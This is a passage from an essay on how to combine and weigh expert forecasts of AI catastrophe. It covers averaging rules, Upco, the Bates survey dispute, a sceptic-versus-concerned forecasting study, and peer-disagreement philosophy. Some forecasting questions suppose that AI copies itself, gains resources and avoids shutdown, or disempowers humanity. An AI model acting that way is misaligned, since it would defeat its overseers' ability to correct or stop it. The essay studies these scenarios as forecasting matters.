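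They also stress that "extreme" means far from the starting probability, rather than from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a forecast of 40% there is more extreme than one of 30%. If several forecasters there have separate reasons to say 30%, extremizing should raise the pooled probability, but many published methods would lower it because they push any number below 50% towards zero.

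In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) studied how well a pooling rule can do in the worst case if nobody knows how the experts' evidence overlaps. They assumed only that each extra expert adds less than the one before, in a precise mathematical sense. With five experts forecasting a quantity such as economic growth, a plain average is guaranteed to achieve at least 34% of the improvement over the starting estimate that someone with all the evidence could achieve. Moving the average away from the starting estimate by a suitable factor raises that guarantee to 41%. If the starting estimate is unknown, no rule can do substantially better than the plain average.

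### Why the starting probability is missing

Weather records give a starting probability for rain in Phoenix, but nothing similar exists for an AI catastrophe. The choice of starting probability changes both the size and the direction of the adjustment. The table extremizes the twelve reviewers' geometric mean of odds, 1.3%, using a = 1.73, the value that Neyman and Roughgarden's factor approaches for large groups. They derived the factor for averages of quantities, so it is only an illustration here.

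| Starting probability | Result after extremizing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 7.8% |

There is an argument for each of these starting points. Reasoning that the catastrophe will either happen or not gives 50%, but applying the same reasoning to every premise gives 1.6% for the whole scenario. Someone who considers how rarely anything has threatened all of humanity could start at 0.1% or far lower, while someone who considers what happened to other animals once humans became more capable than them might start above 10%.

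The reviewers probably also started from different probabilities. If Thorstad began at one in a million and Kokotajlo at 30%, much of the gap between their estimates reflects those starting points, and the formula would treat that part as evidence. They had also read the same report, which reduces the effective number of opinions and is a reason to keep a close to 1. Extremizing their pooled number therefore seems a bad idea, because the result could be wrong by a large factor in either direction and the likely benefit is small.

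### Multiplying the odds

The strongest form of extremizing is a rule that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If one person's probability is p and another's is q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Experts' probabilities can be combined by multiplying their odds. If two experts each give a probability of 2/3, their odds are 2:1 each, and the combined odds are 4:1, or a probability of 4/5. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy: two people who hear each other's opinions can both become more confident than either was before.

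Upco gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if a report of probability q has a likelihood ratio of q / (1 − q). A report of 2/3, for example, would be twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This ratio would be right for a person who started at 50%, reasoned correctly, and used evidence independent of the listener's given the outcome, because that person's odds would equal the likelihood ratio of their evidence.

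Easwaran and colleagues recommend Upco only as a shortcut for people who can't work out the real likelihood ratios, and say that it won't give reasonable results in every case. They prefer it to the arithmetic mean partly because Upco gives the same result whatever order someone hears the opinions in. A person who averages 2% with 30%, then averages the result with 65%, gets 40.5%. If they average 65% with 30% first, then average the result with 2%, they get 24.75%. A reader who has all three numbers can avoid this by averaging them at once, but people often hear opinions one at a time.

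Pettigrew and Weisberg show that laypeople can sometimes resolve disagreements between experts by using Upco, which multiplies the experts' odds. If a layperson with no evidence starts at 50% and hears 90% from one expert and 30% from another, multiplying odds of 9:1 and 3:7 gives 27:7, or 79%. A plain average would give 60%. Upco gives more influence to the expert who has moved further from 50%, which makes sense if that expert has seen more evidence, but not if they are merely bolder.

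The rule's best-known result, that it adds the other person's evidence to one's own, applies to opinions about objective chances. In the example with the coin of unknown bias, each expert could report a probability for every possible bias instead of a single number for the next flip. Multiplying those two sets of probabilities gives the right answer, 3/4, while multiplying only the odds for the next flip gives 4/5. A single probability for an AI catastrophe, like the single number for the next flip, leaves out information the layperson would need to combine the evidence correctly.

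Upco, which multiplies the researchers' odds, can give absurd results when probabilities are low. Suppose one researcher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30% and another puts it at 5%. Their odds are 3:7 and 1:19, which multiply to 3:133, or 2.2%, lower than either estimate. Upco treats 50% as neutral, so even a worried researcher's 30% counts as evidence against the catastrophe.

Suppose instead that both researchers started at 1%. The evidence that took one of them to 30% must have multiplied the odds by about 42, and the other's evidence by about 5. If their evidence is independent, someone who has both pieces should be at 69%. The combined estimate could be 2.2% or 69%, depending on a starting point that neither researcher has stated.

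Upco, which multiplies the forecasters' odds together, gives a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²² for all twelve reviewers, far below the lowest number on the list. Without the two lowest numbers, the result is still about 1 in 90 billion. A reader should use Upco for AI catastrophes only when the forecasters have clearly different evidence and have stated their starting probabilities, and should then divide out the starting odds. Few published forecasts meet either condition.

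### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022, the choice of average changed the result of one survey by a factor of six. The Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the risk from AI, and said that a probability as low as 3% would be a major change. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry by Bates, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6%.

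Bates asked 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's premises but without the 2070 deadline. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by computer, each made by drawing one answer to each step at random from the 42 respondents and multiplying the six. The artificial forecasts had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6% and an arithmetic mean of 9.7%, and more than half were below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

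The method came from a paper on why we see no signs of aliens. Suppose a god flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. Bates argued that the average risk from AI is misleading in the same way, because when six probabilities are multiplied together, one very low one is enough to make the product tiny, however high the others are.

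Several commenters replied that the comparison fails when the quantity is itself a probability. One gave an example in which a person wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with no way to know which. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the right overall probability is 25%. At 25%, a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

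Another commenter found a contradiction in the results. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%.

Bates answered that both averages are only summaries and that the main finding was the spread of possible risks. He weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds because the data were people's forecasts, which that rule has a good record of combining. This defence would be fair if each of the 5,000 numbers were somebody's forecast, but no respondent gave all the answers in a typical artificial chain, which might combine one person's answer on alignment with another's on disempowerment.

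Mixing the answers was a separate problem. It assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be optimistic about the next. A commenter imagined one person who gives each of six steps 10%, for a product of one in a million, and another who gives each step 99%, for a product of 94%. The average of their conclusions is 47%. If a computer mixes their answers, the average step is 54.5% and the average product is only 2.6%, even when the products are averaged with the arithmetic mean.

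Carlsmith's reviewers show the same effect. Nine of them gave probabilities for all six premises, not counting Soares, who picked his six numbers quickly to check a point about method. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities together and averaging the results gives 11.2%. If a computer mixed their answers at random before multiplying, the average would be 5.6%. The average falls because people who expect AI to be hard to align also tend to expect it to be hard to stop, and random mixing combines their high probabilities with optimists' low ones.

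When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. He thought an error of this size was tolerable, given how uncertain everyone was. The geometric mean of odds was also sensitive to the survey's lowest answers. After he dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, it was around 7% for the artificial forecasts.

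The critics were right to object to the 1.6%. If the 5,000 numbers describe possible worlds, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean, 9.7%. If the aim is to pool people's forecasts, the geometric mean of odds is defensible, but it should use the respondents' complete forecasts, which gives 2.3%. Bates was right that a single average hides how differently people see the problem, and that a few low premise probabilities can make the typical answer much lower than the arithmetic mean.

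### Choosing a rule

The arithmetic mean is best when the numbers come from rival accounts of how AI will develop and a reader thinks one of them is roughly right but can't tell which. Using it for the twelve reviewers gives each a one-in-twelve chance of being right. A reader who thinks Soares and Kokotajlo have less than a one-in-six chance between them should give those two less weight in the mean rather than switch to a different rule.

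The geometric mean of odds is better when forecasters are trying to answer the same question with similar methods and their errors are mostly independent. It works best when their numbers are within a factor of a hundred or so of each other and none is zero. If a few are far more extreme than the rest, trimming the extremes or taking the median is safer. Extremizing makes sense only when the forecasters have different evidence and agree on a starting point, and Upco also requires their evidence to be independent.

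The reviewers fit none of these descriptions perfectly. They used the same six premises, which favours averaging their log-odds, but some picture AI so differently that they look more like supporters of rival theories. The median and the trimmed geometric mean of odds both fall between 2% and 3%, so that range is a reasonable summary of what a typical reviewer thinks. A reader deciding how much to spend on prevention has good reason to use a number closer to the arithmetic mean of 16.8% if they take seriously the possibility that the most worried reviewers are right.

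Anyone who publishes a pooled number should therefore give the median and both averages, say whose estimates went into them, and show how the results change without the extreme estimates. A writer who reports only one result can pick anything from 1.3% to 20% for this list and still accurately call it the experts' average. None of these figures includes the reader's own estimate, which needs its own weight.

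## What a wide spread tells the reader

The geometric mean of odds for Carlsmith's twelve reviewers is 1.3%, and it would also be 1.3% if all of them had given that answer. A reader who sees only the pooled number can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or their estimates differed by a factor of 16 million. The spread shows how inaccurate the individual estimates must be, and it should affect how firmly readers hold their own.

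### How far off the reviewers must be

When people give different answers to one question, they can't all be right, and the further apart they are, the larger their errors must be. Let b be the best answer that today's evidence allows, in log-odds. Let x stand for each reviewer's log-odds and m for the average of the twelve. Then

average of (x − b)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − b)²

average of (x − b)² ≥ average of (x − m)².

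The equation holds because the reviewers' distances above and below m cancel out, and the inequality follows because (m − b)² can't be negative. The square root of the right-hand side is the standard deviation, which is 2.0 for the twelve reviewers. Two units of log-odds are a factor of 100 in the odds, so the reviewers' typical distance from the best answer is at least that large, whatever that answer is. Without David Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the standard deviation is 0.95 and the minimum typical distance is a factor of about 9.

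"Typical" here means the root-mean-square distance, which gives large errors extra weight. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 account for about two thirds of the sum of squared distances. If the best answer were 2.3%, seven of the twelve estimates would be within a factor of six of it, while Thorstad's estimate would be off by a factor of more than 100,000. The factor of 9 therefore better describes most of the list, but it is still large, since a person who says 5% and is off by a factor of 9 should have said either 0.6% or 32%.

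A narrow spread wouldn't show that the reviewers were accurate, because they could all have made the same mistake.

Answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were even further apart. Excluding answers of zero, the highest probability a superforecaster gave for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts' answers for 2100 fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, but their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The two groups' medians for 2100 differed only by a factor of eight, so you can't predict a person's answer well from their group.

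Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the same experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as on global warming. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, a bioengineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. The spread on AI therefore probably reflects a lack of data more than a lack of skill.

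### Why disagreement is no reason to say 50%

If wide disagreement among informed people shows that their probabilities are worthless, a reader should keep the estimate they had before seeing them. That estimate need not be 50%, though some readers will settle on 50% because they conclude that nobody knows.

The rule also contradicts itself. Researchers might disagree just as widely about whether the first AI catastrophe will come in the 2030s, the 2040s or the 2050s. Giving each decade 50% adds up to 150%, but the total can't exceed 100% because the first catastrophe can happen in only one decade.

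If the best answer for Carlsmith's scenario were 50%, the reviewers would also have done even worse. Ten of the twelve gave lower probabilities, and their typical error would rise from a factor of 100 to about 570. A reader may have good reason to raise an estimate because of the most worried reviewers' arguments, but not merely because others disagreed with them.

### Resilience

A wide spread should change how much a reader expects to revise their estimate later. An estimate is resilient if its holder expects new evidence to move it only a little. Someone who has flipped a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads. So does someone who has never seen the coin and thinks every possible bias equally likely. If the next flip lands heads, the first person moves to 50.05% and the second to 67%.

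Two readers can both estimate a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe for different reasons. Suppose Maria thinks the risk is 5% on any reasonable account of AI. Tom thinks there is a 20% chance that the worried researchers have the right account, in which case the risk is 24%, and an 80% chance that the sceptics do, in which case it is 0.25%. His overall estimate is 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 0.25%, or 5%.

Suppose a safety test has an 80% chance of a bad result if the worried account is right and a 20% chance if the sceptical one is. A bad result would raise Tom's estimate to 12% and a good one would lower it to 1.6%, while Maria's would stay at 5%. Tom can't predict which way his estimate will move, since he sees a 32% chance of a bad result and his two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average to about 5%.

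Most people who look at Carlsmith's table should be more like Tom, because they can't rule out that Ben Garfinkel is roughly right or that Daniel Kokotajlo is. If Maria and Tom have to decide how much to spend on prevention before they can learn more, their estimates justify the same amount. But Tom has more to gain from research that could show which account is right, and a stronger reason to prefer reversible measures.

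### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an attempt to reduce such a disagreement through long discussion. They brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The other 11, whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

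The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and questioned AI risk experts in seminars. Everyone debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

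The outcome they forecast was narrower than Carlsmith's. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year throughout. A future in which billions of people live on without power over AI systems wouldn't count.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap in the odds shrank from a factor of about 330 to about 210, or by 8% on the log-odds scale. Even this overstates the effect of the discussions, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

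The size of the gap is weak evidence of how far apart two typical researchers are, because the organisers wanted people below 1% and people above 10%. They left out the middle, where four of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers are. The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed by only a factor of eight. People with such firm views may also be unusually hard to persuade, whereas most newcomers at the Harvard talk raised their estimates within about an hour.

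The two groups agreed much more about the long run. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of these would happen.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
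| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians taken separately needn't add up to the overall median. Over the thousand years, the groups' odds differ by a factor of only 1.6. Most of the narrowing comes from counting more kinds of harm, which already reduces the gap before 2100 from a factor of about 210 to 6.5, and the rest comes from the longer deadline.

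Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. A reader who is unsure which group is right is therefore partly unsure about timing.

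The agreement about the next thousand years deserves less trust than it seems to. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead, and people with very different reasons could both choose 30% or 40% because they have nothing better to go on.

### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. A good crux has both a large effect on someone's estimate and a reasonable chance of surprising them. In the study's example, a person whose estimate is 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Their estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The two estimates average 25% when weighted by their probabilities.

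One way to put a value on the crux is to measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a credence p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. With base-10 logarithms, a credence of 25% has an entropy of 0.244. One answer to the crux, with a probability of 0.2, would move the credence to 6.2%, where entropy is 0.101. The other, with a probability of 0.8, would move it to 29.7%, where entropy is 0.264. The expected entropy after the answer is therefore 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.232. Resolving the crux is expected to remove about 0.013, or 5%, of the entropy, while learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

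About half of the concerned participants had at least one question this valuable to them. For half of the sceptics, the best question was worth nearly 10% of what the oracle could tell them. For example, someone whose estimate is 1% might ask about an event with a 20% chance of happening, which would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't.

People with very low estimates can't consistently think a large increase is likely. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1% or above, because a higher chance would push the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%. Many of the sceptics therefore expected the answer to almost any question to leave their estimates nearly unchanged.

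The table gives each group's median answers to five of the questions. Before considering any of them, the median concerned participant gave a probability of 25% and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. Each figure is a separate median, so the answers in a table row don't average exactly to those initial probabilities.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Sceptical: chance | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no |
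|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
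| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could operate outside a laboratory by copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or roughly one percentage point out of more than 20.

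Most of that comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing. If they found the abilities, a sceptic at 0.2% would hardly move and a concerned participant at 22.9% would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap. If they found nothing, the gap would narrow, but only because the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%.

The answers to other questions would probably push the groups further apart. For example, if the five alignment researchers, including Carlsmith's reviewers Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, didn't become less worried, the median concerned participant would become more worried. The median sceptic's level of worry wouldn't change either way.

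Better questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, then wrote 75 questions based on what the interviewees said would change their minds. Eight superforecasters then forecast all 75. In a comparison using some of these questions, those resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. But even the best question, on whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, was worth only 6.3% of what an oracle could tell the forecasters.

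People may also be bad at predicting how they will react. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing increasing numbers of people in two separate events, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if that happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, so events that had raised their estimate now lowered it. Many also expected new AI policies to affect their estimates very little, yet political attention was the most common reason they gave for lowering them.

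One of the five events in the table has very probably happened already, because AI has solved well-known open problems in mathematics since 2023. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but neither expected it to change their view of the danger much. The question about self-copying AI still seems to be open, and it can't resolve "no" before the end of 2030. The superforecaster question is about superforecasters' views in 2030, so it can't resolve before then.

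### Why so much discussion changed so little

The two groups probably don't disagree because they are ignorant of each other's arguments. After the project, each could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms the other used. A few participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, but 80 hours is far more than most readers will ever spend on the question.

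Different starting assumptions probably explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they begin with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current ones. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice.

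People who start with very different probabilities will still disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if they agree completely about what it shows, unless it is very strong. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.01% and a worried researcher at 3%, and both accept that the arguments multiply the odds by ten. They end up at 0.1% and 24%, as far apart in log-odds as before. Evidence that multiplied the odds by a million would take both above 98%, but nobody has evidence that strong about AI.

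Social influence may also have kept the groups from agreeing. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared. Still, people who wait for trusted colleagues to change their minds first will rarely change their own during a debate with strangers, and if everyone in a group is waiting for the others, the group's view may not change at all.

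A third possibility is that the available arguments are too weak to settle the matter. The concerned participants accepted theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. If the sceptics are right that such arguments prove little, they were right not to change their estimates. But their low estimates could still be wrong, because they also rest on a general assumption that the debate couldn't test, namely that change is slow.

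Researchers often fail to agree even when they can run experiments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. The participants in the AI study had no experiment to run, so the small change in their views is weak evidence that either side was being unreasonable.

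All three explanations are probably partly right, but the difference in starting assumptions matters most to a reader. Someone who has heard both cases and still can't choose a probability should ask whether slow historical change or the fate of less capable species is the better comparison for AI. Two months of arguments about details did not settle that question.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

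In May 2026, Lohn proposed that experts stop trying to express all of this in a single probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At least two sides don't, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is your *ignorance*, which comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

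For an AI catastrophe, belief is the strength of the evidence that it will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Lohn shows that the sceptics' original 0.1% and the concerned participants' 25% could in principle go with the same belief:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
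| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

The probability is the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. In this example, the groups agree that there is hardly any evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much there is against it. Lohn doubts that the groups really thought this, since the concerned group gave positive reasons for worry. But nobody asked them how much evidence they saw on each side, and a government might respond differently to "25%, with strong evidence both ways" than to "25%, and we know almost nothing".

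Someone who prefers ordinary probabilities can reply that resilience conveys the same thing. Suppose you think each unseen side has a 1/3 chance of having a star. You are then at 1/3 now, and you can work out where you would be after turning the die over:

| Stars on the unseen sides | Chance | New probability of rolling a star |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1/6 |
| 1 | 44% | 2/6 |
| 2 | 22% | 3/6 |
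| 3 | 4% | 4/6 |

The lowest and highest results equal Lohn's belief and plausibility. The table also shows that 4/6 is very unlikely, which belief and plausibility don't show. A person who had seen all six sides and counted two stars would also say 1/3 but wouldn't expect that estimate to change.

Lohn answers that such a table needs assumptions nobody can justify, in this case that each unseen side has a 1/3 chance of having a star. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites philosophers with a similar worry. They would represent disagreement among peers with a set of probabilities rather than an average, which may overstate how much anyone knows.

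The objection is fair, but Lohn's method also needs assumptions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against it, their combined belief is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflicting evidence. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probabilities.

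For a reader's own estimate, a probability with a range for later revision is easier to use than Lohn's questions about the evidence on each side. "5%, and in two years I could easily be at 1% or 20%" gives the reader a number to act on and shows how little evidence supports it. Lohn's questions are more useful for interviewing someone else, because an expert who says "25%" may never have separated what they know from what they can't rule out.

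## How far to move one's own estimate

A reader whose independent impression is 3%, and who then sees twelve reviewers' estimates, has to decide how far to move towards them. Philosophers have mostly argued about a simpler case, in which two people disagree despite knowing the same things and being equally good at judging them. Some think the two should meet halfway, others that the better reading of the evidence deserves extra weight, and others that people should set their own opinions almost entirely aside.

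### Meeting half way

Five people at a restaurant agree to split the bill evenly, and two of them work out each person's share in their heads. One calculates $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times before, and when their answers differed, each was right about half the time. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that both should now treat the two answers as about equally likely, even though each remembers a calculation that seemed correct.

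Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same policy under the name "equal weight view". It applies to epistemic peers, people you would expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree. Suppose you and a peer judge many close horse races and never learn who won. If you were 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70. You would have decided that you were the better judge merely because your peer kept disagreeing with you. Elga finds that absurd and concludes that you should be 50% confident each time.

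The view lets you dismiss some answers. If your friend says each share is $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks you can ignore that answer. You have checked your own answer against the total, a check that rarely goes wrong, and your friend evidently hasn't.

Confidence alone doesn't justify ignoring a peer. Suppose you add up the numbers on a friend's lottery ticket, see that the total doesn't match the winning number, and are 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. If your friend then adds them up and gets the winning number, you should be much less sure, because either of you could have made a mistake. Christensen's rule is to judge who probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A reader who dismisses a researcher because "the argument for AI catastrophe fails" breaks this rule if that argument is what they disagree about.

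The usual objection to equal weighting is that it would leave people with no firm opinions on politics, religion or philosophy, where clever and well-informed people hold every position. Elga replies that such people are rarely peers in the required sense. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even before they discuss it.

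Elga accepts that people will then defer most to those who share their views on related questions. This is a weakness for a reader of AI forecasts. Someone who doubts that today's AI systems can plan will trust the researchers who share that doubt. But a layperson's opinion about planning is usually as unreliable as their opinion about catastrophe, so it is a poor basis for choosing whom to believe.

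### Letting the evidence count

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that equal weighting ignores the evidence. Suppose two peers study the same material, which supports a probability of about 20% for some claim. One says 20%, and the other misreads the material and says 80%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the material was. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. The equal-weight view implies that they are reasonable to settle on 80%, although neither had a good reason for a high number.

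Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, counts both the original evidence and the opinions. The person who correctly said 20% should move up a little but stay below 50%. Kelly shows why opinions matter with the example of a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture. Several colleagues check it independently, and each declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less certain, because competent people seldom all miss a good proof.

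As more people independently reach the same answer, their agreement matters more relative to the original evidence. Kelly warns that agreement among many people is weak evidence when they have learned from each other. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that most trained at Harvard rejected. Each group had largely followed its teachers, so counting every philosopher's view as independent would overstate the evidence on both sides.

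Kelly's view is hard to apply because, in the 20% and 80% case, the peer who misread the evidence may feel just as sure as the one who read it correctly. Kelly answers that peers who have compared reasons can sometimes see where the other went wrong. That helps a reader who has studied the arguments about AI closely. But someone who knows only the reviewers' numbers has no reasons to compare, and Kelly agrees that such a reader can reasonably average the numbers.

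### Deferring almost completely

Defenders of strong epistemic modesty think your own opinion should count no more than that of an equally reliable person, and less than an expert's. Suppose Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, his peer, gives 40%. Oliver, who hasn't seen the tree, should say 60%. Over 10,000 such trees, Oliver would do better by averaging their estimates than by favouring either person. Adam could do equally well by copying Oliver. If Adam instead raised the 60% because the leaves looked like oak leaves to him, he would be counting his own impression twice.

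If every peer's estimate counts equally, a reader with many peers should give their own very little weight. A reader who counted all twelve of Carlsmith's reviewers as independent peers would give their own estimate one thirteenth of the weight. Elga accepts this consequence, arguing that if 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you get a different answer, you should believe them.

Applying modesty to itself causes trouble, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject the strong version. Elga (2010) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that any view requiring people to move toward the other side in every disagreement can lead to incoherent advice when the disagreement is about that view. Elga instead settles for a rule that exempts disagreements about disagreement. The exemption looks a little arbitrary, but it needn't worry a reader whose question is about AI.

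A more practical worry is that nobody would produce new arguments if everybody deferred. Defenders of modesty reply that researchers can keep developing and publishing their own views (their independent impressions) while privately believing something closer to the consensus (their all-things-considered credences). This only works if they say which of the two they are giving.

Deference has limits even in easy cases. Elga would adopt a local forecaster's 60% chance of rain, but if the forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, Elga would conclude that the forecaster had gone mad.

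### Lay readers and divided experts

A lay reader is rarely a peer of the people in Carlsmith's table. Most of the reviewers had spent far longer on the subject, and all had read a long report that most readers will only skim. Elga's test for a peer is who would more often be right if the two disagreed, and that is usually the researcher. On the equal-weight view, the reader should then move more than half way towards the researcher's estimate.

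The researcher's advantage may cover only some questions, though. Elga points out that someone can be your peer in arithmetic but not in ethics. An engineer who trains language models knows far more than a reader about how they behave in tests, but not necessarily about how governments would react to a disaster. A reader who has spent a career in emergency planning may well be a better judge of Carlsmith's disempowerment premise.

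In *Disagreement in a Group*, Eder distinguishes being one side of a disagreement from consulting experts who disagree with each other. Most readers are in the second position, and they can't settle on an estimate by deferring to the experts, because Ben Garfinkel's is 0.4% and Daniel Kokotajlo's is 65%.

Choosing a field to defer to is just as hard. If someone in the early 1940s had asked whether a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one was possible, explosives specialists would probably have said no, and Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. The physicists were the right people to ask, but an outsider needed to know some physics to see that. For AI, the candidates include machine learning researchers, safety researchers, superforecasters and economists, and the choice already depends on what one thinks the danger is.

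Deferring to experts rules out some estimates. A lay reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% or at zero is outside the range of estimates in the table and would need an exceptional reason to stay there. Within that range, the reader has to combine the experts' estimates and decide how much weight to give the result.

### How Carlsmith responded to the superforecasters

Carlsmith faced a version of this choice in 2023, when the superforecasters gave his scenario a 1% probability, compared with 5% in his report. He had already raised his own estimate to above 10%. If he still held that view, his odds were at least 11 times theirs, up from about five times at 5%. He moved towards them somewhat but not heavily, and gave three reasons.

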